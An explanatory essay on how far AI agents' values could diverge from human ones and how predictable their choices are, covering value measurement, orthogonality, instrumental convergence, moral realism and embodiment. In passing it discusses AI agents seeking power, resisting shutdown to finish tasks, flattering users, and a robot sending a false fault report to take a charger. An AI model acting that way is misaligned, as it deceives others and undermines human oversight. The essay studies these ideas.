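# How far artificial agents' values and heuristics could diverge from human ones, and how well their choices can be predicted

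## What it means for an agent's values to diverge from human ones

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses among actions to bring about some result, such as answering a customer, booking a flight, editing a program or steering a robot. When its choices consistently favour some results over others, it is useful to describe those preferences as the agent's values. Value divergence is the extent to which an agent's values or habits of judgement differ from people's, beyond the differences that already exist among people. People predict one another's behaviour partly by assuming a similar body, similar needs and a similar upbringing. An artificial agent's preferences come from other sources, so predictions that rely on this assumption may be wrong.

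### Values, heuristics and intuitions

A value is a systematic preference, a standard by which an agent ranks options across many situations. Social scientists who study people use the word in a similar way. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) gives human values six features. They are beliefs closely tied to feeling; they refer to desirable goals; they apply beyond particular actions and situations; they serve as standards for judging; people rank them by importance; and the trade-off among competing values guides action. For artificial agents, the tie to feeling can be left out, because we can ask whether a machine ranks honesty above convenience in a sales call, a tax return and a game without settling whether it feels anything.

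Values are hard to observe because they apply across situations, and any one choice can serve several of them. Schwartz points out that someone who names free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant, or may be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. He also cites an experiment on a four-item questionnaire that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists. Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed the number of people in each class. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a value as what someone holds important, a belief as what someone holds true, and a preference as what someone selects over something else. A forced-choice test, which makes an agent pick one of two options, records preferences in this sense. Inferring a value takes many consistent choices in varied settings.

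A heuristic is a quick rule of judgement that works well enough in the cases from which the agent learned it. *Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) defines it as a mental process that ignores some of the available information and does not compute a best answer. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) adds that the process may be conscious or unconscious, and that we can find out how well it works in an uncertain world only by experiment.

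An intuition is a judgement that an agent reaches without explicit reasoning, based on what it has learned or inherited. Heuristics produce many intuitions. In *Moral Intuition*, Gigerenzer (2023) argues that social heuristics guide moral intuitions, and that the same heuristic can solve both moral and non-moral problems. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) argues that how far an intuition can be trusted depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

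Suppose two customers in a café each find a wallet on the floor. Both put the owner's interest above their own gain. One follows the rule "give it to whoever is in charge" and hands the wallet to the person behind the counter. The other looks inside for a name and phone number. They share a value but use different heuristics, and the owner usually gets the wallet back either way. But if the person behind the counter is a thief, the first customer's rule fails, and an onlooker who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that this customer cares less about the owner.

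Another customer also hands wallets over the counter, but does it to stay out of trouble and would keep the money if nobody could find out. This customer has the first one's heuristic without the value. The two act alike in the café but would act differently if they found a wallet in an empty street. Gigerenzer argues that moral behaviour generally depends on both the mind and the environment, which is why conduct in one familiar setting is weak evidence of the values behind it.

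### How a language model comes to make choices

Most artificial agents now have a language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust these numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in a very large body of mostly human text. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that predicts text well is not necessarily good at any other given task, or safe to use.

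In post-training, the later stages of training, developers use examples, ratings and rewards to shape how the model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, developers turn these comparisons into a reward function, and training adjusts the model so that its answers earn more reward. OpenAI researchers who applied this method to GPT-3, an early language model, wrote that it aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

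The raters can reward the answers they see, but they have no direct way to reward the motive behind them. An onlooker in the café has the same limitation when rewarding people for handing over wallets.

### What researchers have meant by "values"

Value alignment is the effort to bring a model's behaviour into line with what people care about. In August 2026, Smart and colleagues published a review of how researchers in the field understand values. They started with four highly cited papers and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, excluded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value, whether it treats values as measurable, and whose values it considers. Each question allowed two substantive answers or "not applicable".

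One review found that 79% of the papers it covered neither defined nor described values, while 90% treated values as measurable. Most (82%) measured preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9% worked from principles. In total, 91% did not specify which group of humans they were referring to.

The 90% figure is more reliable than the 79% figure. Annotators agreed 88.8% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, with a kappa of 0.54 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect). They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, with a kappa of only 0.22. The text of the review puts agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the rates it lists for each question average about 70%. The choice of starting papers also matters, because all four belong to the line of work on training models with human comparisons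 and ratings, and papers that cite them were always likely to talk about preferences.

Readers who see a number for "value alignment" should check what the researchers counted. A rater who picks the politer of two answers may care about respect, or may have been tired and picked it because it was shorter.

### Possible, likely, large, dangerous

People often conflate four claims when they argue about artificial agents' values. One is that an agent could be highly capable and still want something that no person wants. An example is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis could be true even if no one ever built such an agent.

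Whether divergence is likely depends on which agents training actually produces. The philosopher Marcus Arvan, whose argument Smart and colleagues summarise, argues that a later departure from what people wanted is vastly more probable than continued good behaviour, because any training data are finite and infinitely many functions fit them and then depart from what people wanted. The premise about functions looks right, but counting functions gives a probability only with some account of how training selects among them, and training does not select at random. Infinitely many rules also fit everything a person has done so far, yet that person's friends can still predict next week's behaviour tolerably well. The argument therefore supports the claim that divergence is possible, but leaves open whether it is likely.

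Judging whether an agent's values diverge widely from human ones requires a unit of measurement. An agent may differ from people on nearly every question, but by too little for anyone to notice.

How dangerous an agent is depends on more than how far its values diverge from human ones, mainly on what it has the power to do. An agent that ranks finishing a job slightly above asking permission is a minor problem if it drafts letters and a serious one if it can move money. A large difference in taste in poetry harms nobody. An agent could also have values well within the human range and still be dangerous, because that range includes the values of swindlers.

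### A human baseline

The obvious way to judge whether a divergence is large is to compare it with how much people disagree with one another. No single person's answer represents all humans, and an agent that disagrees with one person may agree with another. Groups also differ: Yun and colleagues describe a survey about values for responsible AI in which practitioners put more weight on fairness, while the general public put safety, privacy and performance first.

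A simple measure of excess disagreement follows from this. Take the mean disagreement between the agent and a person, and subtract the mean disagreement between one person and another:

excess = mean |agent − person| − mean |person − person|

Suppose three people rate how acceptable an act is on a scale from 1 to 10 and give it 6, 7 and 8, while the agent gives it 4. The agent's rating differs from theirs by 2, 3 and 4 points, a mean of 3. The three pairs of people differ by 1, 1 and 2 points, a mean of 1.33. The excess is the difference between these means, 1.67 points. With many acts, one computes both means for each act and averages each over all the acts.

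The excess can be negative. If the agent had answered 7, its distances would have been 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.67, and the excess would have been −0.67. This is because 7 is in the middle of the human answers, and the middle is closer to those answers, on average, than they are to each other. A negative excess therefore doesn't mean that the agent is more human than the people it is compared with.

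In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared how much a language model's review scores differ from humans' with how much humans' scores differ from one another. They took 7,083 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with three to five human reviews, and had the model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fill in the same review form. On the overall rating, from 1 to 10, the model differed from a human reviewer by 1.831 points on average, and human reviewers differed from one another by 1.397, an excess of 0.434 for the model. Most of the model's difference from humans would therefore also be found between two humans. For clarity of presentation, the two figures were practically equal (0.685 and 0.684). For reviewers' stated confidence, from 1 to 5, the model differed from humans by 0.614 and humans differed from one another by 0.783, so the excess was negative.

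A single number of this kind doesn't show the direction of the divergence. In the example above, an agent that answers 10 has the same excess, 1.67, as the one that answers 4, though the first approves of the act far more than people do and the second far less. The number can also hide cultural differences within the human sample. Imagine four people, two from a community that rates an act 2 and two from a community that rates it 8. The mean disagreement among them is 4. An agent that answers 2 has a mean distance of 3 from the four, so its excess is −1, although it matches one community perfectly and is 6 points away from the other. An agent that answers 5 also has an excess of −1, although it agrees with nobody. Computing the excess separately for each community distinguishes the two agents, giving 0 and 6 for the first and 3 and 3 for the second.

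Comparing verdicts also leaves out the reasons behind them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared the answers of human annotators and seven language models on 500 moral test items. For three of the five kinds of item, the annotators and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. The three strongest models matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. In one item, a driver who is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says no, because the car is stolen. Every annotator and model rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong.

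On everyday moral cases, the overlap between the reasons a person chose and those a model chose was 0.350, where 1 would mean identical lists. The overlap between two people was 0.420, only slightly higher. Both figures rest on five annotators who share a broadly Central European background. Members of a more varied panel would probably agree less with each other, which might shrink the gap, but it might grow if the models' choices reflect values close to those of this panel's culture. Machidon and colleagues also stress that the models' stated reasons may not be what produced their verdicts.

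Ratings can also shift while the ranking behind them hardly changes. Qin and colleagues added instructions telling the model how selective the conference is, including one to choose the lower rating when in doubt. The model's average distance from the mean human rating fell from 1.577 to 0.942, but the correlation between its ranking of the papers and the human ranking rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. Since a value is a standard for ranking, these instructions mostly changed how the model used the rating scale.

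### Three things to predict

An observer may want to predict a single choice, how often an agent makes some kind of choice across many cases, or the outcome. Being able to predict one of these does not mean being able to predict the others.

The peer-review data show that a forecast can be accurate on average but wrong about individual cases. In another version of the instructions, Qin and colleagues supplied historical score patterns and told the model to form a rating and then usually lower it by about a point. The model's average rating then came within 0.052 points of the human average, and it scored 48.2% of papers above their human mean and 43.8% below. Using the human ratings to forecast the model's would have given nearly the right average but missed by 0.961 points on a typical paper. The averages were close largely because the model was told to lower its ratings, so their closeness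 is not evidence that it judged papers as the reviewers did. Such a forecast could help a conference estimate how many papers would clear a threshold, but an author could not rely on it to predict the verdict on a single paper.

An observer can sometimes predict an outcome but not the choice that leads to it, or the choice but not the outcome. A regular at the café might be confident that a lost wallet will reach its owner by evening, but have no idea whether the finder will take it to the counter or ring the number inside. If the finder is a customer who always goes to the counter, the choice is easy to predict, but whether the owner gets the wallet back depends on who is working that day.

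## How far values could differ in principle, and what common ancestry adds

Suppose an assessor has to judge an artificial agent before a company deploys it, and knows only that the agent is capable and did not evolve. The assessor can still reason from what intelligence requires of any agent and from which human traits come from evolution.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Such skill can serve any goal, even counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom argues that an artificial agent need not care about food, injury, predators or its young, whereas it would not be very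 surprising if an alien did, because the alien would have evolved.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot act on it. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

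One of his arguments starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that pursues whatever reward it is given about as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, but he supposes that an agent like it tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and share its goal. If it would succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the agent designing it is not. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to hold that even this agent would fail for at least one goal.

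He also imagines an oracle, a system far more intelligent than people that accurately answers questions about the consequences of possible actions. If it were connected to an agent of modest intelligence that wants only paperclips, the agent could ask which action would produce the most paperclips, then take it. Together they would be highly intelligent and still want only paperclips. It is hard to see what would prevent this, since a swindler can likewise use a good accountant's skills for his own ends.

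These arguments concern which agents could exist, not which are likely. Armstrong points out that real designers will use particular methods and aim for a narrow range of goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom makes a separate engineering claim that an agent with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He made it in 2012, before developers began building agents from large models of human text, and it is much less obvious for those agents.

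### Different goals, similar means

Agents with very different goals often need the same means. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π and one that wants to count sand both need electricity and computers, and neither can continue if someone switches it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He lists five things that agents with a wide range of final goals would have reason to want: to keep existing, keep their present final goals, reason better, have better technology, and have more resources. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, has reason to keep that goal because it can expect fewer paperclips if someone makes it want staples instead. But an agent with reliable expert advice may have little reason to improve its own reasoning, and an agent may change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

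Instrumental convergence limits how far agents diverge in conduct, even if their final goals have nothing in common. It also makes those goals harder to infer, because conduct that serves almost any goal is poor evidence of which goal an agent has. An agent that saves up computing time, for example, may want it for medical research or for calculating digits of π. Convergence does not make individual actions easy to predict either, because, as Bostrom warns, a very intelligent agent might gather resources in ways that would not occur to us.

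Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much one can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. He represents those goals by a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number from 0 to 1, and assumes that the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Because the goals are unknown, he draws the utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling any function out. He counts something as a convergent goal if an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to pursue it.

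Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. If the agent's utilities are random, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so it goes right with probability 2/3. Having more outcomes within reach is, roughly, what Tarsney means by power. Now suppose the left door offers a choice of A or B and the right door a choice of C or D. The agent goes right with probability 1/2, and knowing that agents tend to like power does not help predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no convergent notion of power can rank every set of options an agent might face. But if one door keeps 99 of 100 outcomes open and the other leads only to the remaining one, the agent chooses the first door with probability 0.99. This fits his conclusion that convergence predicts best when an agent has a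 good chance of near-absolute power.

These probabilities apply to agents with random goals, which trained agents do not have. An agent may also reject a means that would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power would be useful to many agents does not show that they would pursue it, let alone far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

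Thorstad's example works because he has scruples, but the assessor does not yet know whether the agent has any. An agent with one goal and no competing values would almost certainly choose a means that serves that goal. How well convergence predicts an agent's choices therefore depends on what else the agent values.

### Moral truth

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is right and act on it. If so, high intelligence limits how far an agent's values can stray from the right ones. The agent's values might still differ from people's if most people are wrong about morality.

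Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out the main arguments that a superintelligent agent would have to be moral, and rejects them. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a more intelligent agent could too, and would see that making paperclips is not worth a life. Peter Railton adds that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung replies that knowing what one ought to do is different from wanting to do it. An agent that wants only paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics and still have no reason to change its goal, since doing so would mean fewer paperclips. People do revise their goals, but Dung notes that they keep their basic drives for food and oxygen, and that machines may differ from people in this respect.

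The mathematician Olle Häggström has put forward a more formal argument with three premises: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligent agent would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three hold, the agent would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. At most 41% could therefore hold both views, and the true figure is probably lower, because Dung expects believers in objective moral truth to be less drawn to internalism than other philosophers are.

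He replies that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement. If a professor of ethics gives faultless advice but is never moved by it, an internalist says that the professor's "ought" does not express a genuine moral judgement. The internalist does not deny that such a professor could exist. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and goes on killing, internalism implies only that the machine was not sincere.

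This defeats the claim that intelligence guarantees good values. It is weaker against Railton's suggestion that intelligence and moral sensitivity usually develop together, which is a claim about how learning works. Against that suggestion, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, even a video-game score it can collect by going round in circles. He leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the range of abilities an agent needs in the real world.

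### The explosion of options

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real-world intelligence requires a rich set of values. An agent deciding what to do next faces far more possible sequences of events than it could ever examine. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, forms. An agent with a single goal and no other guide would have to score every possibility. Heylighen calls this the frame problem.

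In his account, living things avoid it because their values direct their attention to what matters, while language models avoid it because they have learned from human text which continuations are plausible and have absorbed the writers' values along with their knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. If someone asked one for a highly efficient paperclip factory, it would not propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

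There are too many possibilities to search exhaustively. But chess programs, which have no values beyond chess, beat the best human players without exhaustive search by estimating which positions are promising. These estimates are heuristics, which have to suit the goal but not human beings. Heylighen answers that such heuristics work only in their own domain, and that acting in the open world takes a much broader set of values. Yet broad good sense about steel, weather and customers could still serve a strange final goal, much as a fraudster's good sense about people serves fraud. Heylighen's argument gives a reason to expect agents made from human text to share many human judgements of relevance, but it does not show that other combinations are impossible.

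Heylighen argues similarly against instrumental convergence, saying that no agent could list, let alone remove, everything that might interfere with making paperclips, from termites to sunspots. That is true, but an agent can find it worthwhile to remove one obstacle without listing the rest, just as people save money without first listing every emergency it might pay for.

### Interpreting a strange agent

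The philosopher Donald Davidson's work suggests a different kind of limit, on what we could recognise as an agent with values. He imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language without a dictionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes a theory of meaning, in his sense, as an empirical theory built to interpret speakers, including those in a supermarket queue. The interpreter needs to know what speakers believe to tell what they mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of them. If a woman says the same strange word whenever it rains, the interpreter takes her to be talking about rain. If she then picks up an umbrella, the interpreter takes her to want to stay dry.

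Davidson thought that if no interpretation makes a creature largely reasonable by our standards, we have no grounds for treating its noises as speech or its movements as choices. We could not then credit it with values, so we could not say that its values differ from ours.

Davidson's argument excludes an agent that differs from us in everything at once, but it leaves room for one that shares most of our beliefs and wants something dreadful. An agent that wants only paperclips, for example, believes that steel is hard and that factories need power, and it takes sensible steps towards its goal, so we find it easy to interpret. A follower of Davidson might object that wanting nothing but paperclips is too odd to count as wanting. Bostrom allows for this, noting that a powerful system might steer events towards some goal without having any clear counterpart of beliefs and desires. An assessor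 would still have to deal with such a system, even if the word "value" no longer applied to it.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected to Davidson's view that people could translate any language. He imagined superintelligent Martians whose language is mostly beyond human understanding. Mantykoski replies in *Untranslatable Languages* that Williamson confuses intelligence with rationality. The Martians might be far cleverer than we are and still reason in ways we could recognise. This is somewhat encouraging for an assessor, but translating a language might take more time than the assessor has, even if it is possible in principle.

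### What people inherit

People's values come from a limited part of the range of possible goals. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, informally divide them into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they draw on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The panic system, for example, activates when a young animal is separated from its mother. These systems depend largely on regions beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and those regions differ less between species than the cortex does.

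If the division is right, it helps explain how people can predict strangers from other cultures. A visitor to a foreign town may not understand the funeral rites but can see that the family is grieving. Sarma and Hay also suggest that some conflicts between people's values are more superficial than they look. For example, if one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian because they want noodles, both would be happy with Thai.

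Sarma and Hay also imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious but does not recognise that the family loves it. A human cook would not need to be told. Shared emotional systems still leave a lot undecided, since people with the same capacity for care have very different views about which animals to eat. The article is a proposal and reports no experiment of its own. Sarma and Hay suggest that designers might deliberately give a machine a mammalian starting point, and they warn against assuming that a machine without one will resemble us.

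### The bitter berry

Heylighen explains how inherited values work using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector, which acts as a substitute for natural selection. Natural selection removes animals that eat poison. Taste is a vicarious selector because bitterness can make an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it.

Many poisonous plants taste bitter, so animals that disliked bitterness tended to leave more offspring, and the dislike spread. An animal alive today can follow the heuristic "spit out what tastes bitter" without knowing anything about poison. The heuristic sometimes fails, because some sweet fruits are poisonous and some bitter ones are harmless. Evolution has added other heuristics that work at a distance, so that an animal can see a thorn bush and go round it without first feeling pain. Learning can also override inherited heuristics,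 as it does in people who come to like coffee. But since nearly everyone starts with the same dislike of bitterness, one person can predict the face another will make on biting into a bitter berry, without knowing anything else about them.

A language model can't taste a berry, and nothing happens to it if it recommends the wrong one. If someone asks whether to eat a bitter wild berry, the model will probably advise against it, because people have often written that advice. Its closest counterpart to spitting out the berry may be a trained refusal, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb. Heylighen treats reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection, since the finished model tends to avoid responses that earned poor feedback in training, without anyone having to object again.

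But a bitter taste signals poison, while a low rating signals a person's dissatisfaction, so the typical mistakes differ. An animal may swallow a sweet poison, and a model may give a pleasing answer that is false. Heylighen expects language models to flatter their users rather than compete with them. He says that they have acquired preferences but not inherent values, because their preferences are not based on any need to sustain themselves. A habit that a model learned from feedback may still be as easy to predict as one that an animal inherited, but only tests can show whether it is.

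A robot with a battery is closer to the animal. Suppose it goes to its charger whenever its charge falls below 20%. The low reading is a proxy for the shutdown it would otherwise face, and an observer can predict the trip to the charger as confidently as a hungry dog's trip to its bowl. But an engineer chose the 20%, and a robot that runs flat will restart when someone plugs it in, whereas starvation kills a dog. Heylighen also points out that a robot's body is mostly hard, inert material, while an animal has a vast network of hormones, nerves, cells and organs that respond to changes in its condition. A dog that feels hunger almost certainly also feels pain and fear, but the robot may have no similar response besides its charging rule.

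### What an assessor can infer from ancestry

Agents can arrive at the same preference by different routes, so different ancestry does not show that their values differ. A language model, unlike an alien, has also learned from human text. Bostrom lists inheritance from a human template as one way to predict a machine's motives, but he had in mind a detailed copy of a brain. Text is a much looser copy of the people who wrote it, so the assessor has to find out how much of their motives it preserved.

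Ancestry also doesn't show how large a difference is. Bostrom pictures all human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close together. Even if he is right about the size of that space, an assessor still doesn't know where a given agent lies in it.

Heylighen infers that artificial agents have no urge to survive or dominate because natural selection did not shape them. That is a good reason not to expect an inherited urge, but an agent with a task may have another reason to keep running. Tarsney borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Whether the agent acts on that reason depends on its other values, just as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing the bank.

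An artificial agent may have some human values without the others. If a person has one ordinary human concern, we can usually assume they have many of the others, but with an artificial agent each concern needs its own evidence. A household robot that is gentle with the family dog may have learned to be gentle only with dogs, so an assessor would have to check separately how it treats the cat.

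## Whether a body brings an agent closer to human values or takes it further away

Embodiment is having a body, real or simulated, whose senses, needs and abilities shape what the agent learns. If people's values come partly from their bodies, giving an artificial agent a body might make its values more like theirs, even though it has no mammalian ancestors. But a machine's body, such as a household robot's, is very different from a human one, so having it might instead make the agent's values less like people's.

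Suppose a nursing home is considering a robot that carries meals to residents. It has wheels, an arm, cameras and a battery. It feels no pain, had no childhood, and a technician can replace any of its parts.

### The argument from specific form

In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) argues that people will struggle to understand the values of agents whose bodies are very different from their own. He starts from an agent's specific form, its whole make-up from limbs and sensors down to cells or circuits. This form determines the agent's perceptual space, the terms in which it experiences its surroundings, and shapes its drives, such as hunger in an animal. Form and surroundings together determine the agent's affordances, the actions available to it there. For example, a nurse can climb a staircase that a robot on wheels could only fall down. As the agent acts, it learns how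 its world works and comes to prefer some things to others, and its values are implicit in those preferences. Agents with different forms therefore live in different worlds, and even two artificial agents may not share one.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that people cannot imagine what being a bat is like for the bat. Minai accepts this but says we can still guess why a bird flies off when we approach, because we run from danger too. Animals share our basic biology, many of our needs and hazards, and some evolved drives. An artificial agent would have no kin, would be immune to the chemicals that poison us, would not age and die as animals do, and could copy its mind. Minai expects such agents to be far more inscrutable than any animal.

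Minai's own account of intelligence gives a reason to expect less strangeness than this. He holds that any generally intelligent agent needs curiosity and a sense of self-preservation, and that self-preservation leads to more specific drives such as avoiding risk. If so, a nurse who sees the robot back away from the stairs can guess why, just as she can with the bird. The argument for strangeness is therefore stronger for what an agent perceives and how it acts than for its most basic drives. It also comes from a position paper about future agents that learn for themselves throughout their lives, and the paper reports no experiment.

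### The argument from a shared world

By contrast, the philosopher Joe Cruz (2019) concludes in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* that real agents are very likely to share our moral foundations. He still accepts Bostrom's point that a highly intelligent agent could in principle have almost any goal.

For Cruz, a fully intelligent agent can handle open-ended problems in real settings, as people and some animals do, and not just excel at chess. He argues that this takes a body, because thinking depends on constant feedback between an agent and its surroundings. For example, the nerve cells that drive a leech's swimming fire too slowly to produce useful strokes unless the leech gets normal feedback from the water. The body can be simulated, provided that the agent perceives and thinks as if it had a real one.

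Any such agent that lives among us will face the conditions that Cruz thinks gave rise to human morality. Resources are finite, so it will have to deal with others who want the same things. It will have to work with others to do as well as it can, and it will depend on tools, buildings, knowledge and customs that others have made. Cruz concludes that artificial agents' values will probably vary no more than human values do. He does not claim that these agents will behave well, since people often behave badly.

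Cruz's claim that intelligence requires a body is open to doubt. He concedes that some well-known experiments in the field failed to replicate, including one in which people gripped a pencil in their mouths. His leech example shows that swimming needs water, but it does not come close to showing that planning a week's menus needs limbs. He can reply that an agent without a body, or one with bizarre goals, would not seem to us intelligent in the full sense. But this makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition, which is little help to a nursing home that has bought a clever machine with odd priorities.

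### Where the two arguments part

Both writers reject the idea that intelligence is a calculation that a designer can attach to any body. They disagree about whether two agents in the same building live in the same world in the respects that shape values. Cruz holds that they do if they share resources, colleagues and tools. Minai holds that an agent's world consists of what the surroundings offer that particular agent, so a robot and a resident in one room may have little in common.

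In the nursing home, each view is right about different things. Residents eat the soup, while the robot only has to avoid spilling it. The robot also needs wall sockets, which hardly matter to the residents. But they all share a narrow corridor, so they need some rule about who gives way. An assessor can reasonably expect the robot to learn such a rule, but should not assume it will understand why cold soup disappoints a resident.

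The shared conditions also do not determine how an agent responds to them. When two agents need the same resource, Cruz says they can resolve this through conflict, deception, dividing the resource or changing a goal. A robot could take another robot into account by sending it a false fault report to get the only free charger. Scarcity makes agents face questions of fairness, but they may answer them differently. Cruz could reply that people also cheat, and that he promised only that agents would vary as humans do. But human variation may be limited partly by things that a robot's body lacks.

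### A body without pain, childhood or fixed parts

Pain helps people see what is wrong with spilling hot soup in someone's lap. The meal robot may register the soup's temperature only as a number. Minai would predict this, since the robot and the residents do not share the hazard. Cruz says it is an open question whether machines could have bodily feelings such as disgust. He thinks that a machine whose moral judgements involved no such reactions, or simulations of them, would seem "off" to us and might not count as intelligent. He is predicting our opinion of such a machine, which would not stop anyone from building one. His point about scarcity applies even to a robot that feels nothing, because it still needs the charger.

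Childhood poses a harder problem for Cruz's argument. Moral foundations theory, an account of moral intuitions from social psychology, holds that human concern about suffering began with parents' care for their young. Cruz concedes that an artificial agent need not start out helpless or have parents, so it may lack the foundations that this theory describes. He answers that his own foundations are more basic. They may be, but they provide less basis for concern about suffering. Working with someone requires taking their aims into account, and a good poker player does that with opponents without caring what happens to them. His argument therefore gives us much more reason to expect a robot that bargains well with the staff than one that is kind to a resident who has nothing to offer it.

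Minai thinks designers could give agents something like a childhood by training them in stages and teaching values at each stage, before their abilities outgrow the lessons. Developers usually train a capable model first and then correct its behaviour, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. The comparison is flawed because such a model, unlike that adult, has learned mostly from human text, which is full of people praising and blaming one another.

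Replaceable parts weaken the claim that an agent does best by working with others. If an agent can copy its mind, it can work with its copies instead. Twenty copies of the meal robot would still depend on someone for electricity and still meet nurses in the corridor, but they would need people less with every job they learned to do for one another. Replaceable parts also change what counts as serious damage. A robot that breaks an arm waits for a new one, while a resident who breaks a hip may never walk again. The robot's own history gives it no reason to treat the broken hip as worse, so someone has to teach it that.

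### Giving a machine something to lose

Some researchers propose making machines vulnerable, so that care for others could grow out of their care for themselves. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent has reason to keep its options open if it can be damaged and will eventually stop working unless it looks after itself. The paper calls an agent's influence over its possible futures empowerment. Other agents can widen or narrow those futures, so over a long period the agent often benefits from keeping those agents in good condition. It may also come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself, because it can predict them and act through them much as it does with its own limbs.

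Christov-Moore and colleagues offer definitions, an argument and suggestions for simulations, but they did not build anything. They define a mortal agent as one that can reach states from which it expects no recovery and from which nobody resets it. A robot whose owner restores it from a backup every night is therefore not mortal, however often it is damaged. Designers who wanted a mortal robot would have to withhold the backup, and few nursing homes would pay for a robot without one.

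They also acknowledge that an agent with a stake in its own survival might resist being switched off, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They have no measurements to compare the two risks.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated how an agent with its own needs could come to care about another agent's needs. Their simplest game has two agents, each with either high or low energy. At each step, high energy drops to low with probability 0.1. One agent, the possessor, controls the food and is the only one that can act. It can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass the food, which makes its partner's energy high.

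The possessor learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is proportional to how much its drive falls, where the drive measures how far the possessor is from the state it should be in. The drive is about 0.05 (−ln 0.95) when the possessor's energy is high and about 3.00 (−ln 0.05) when it is low.

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor eats, its own drive stays where it is. If it passes the food, it runs a 10% risk that its drive will rise by 2.94, an expected loss of about 0.29. Passing therefore never pays, even if the possessor can see that the partner is hungry. Yoshida and Man then coupled the two agents by adding half the partner's drive to the possessor's:

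D = D<sub>possessor</sub> + 0.5 × D<sub>partner</sub>

Passing the food now lowers this total by 1.47 through the partner. After subtracting the 0.29, the possessor expects to gain about 1.18 on the next step, so it shares.

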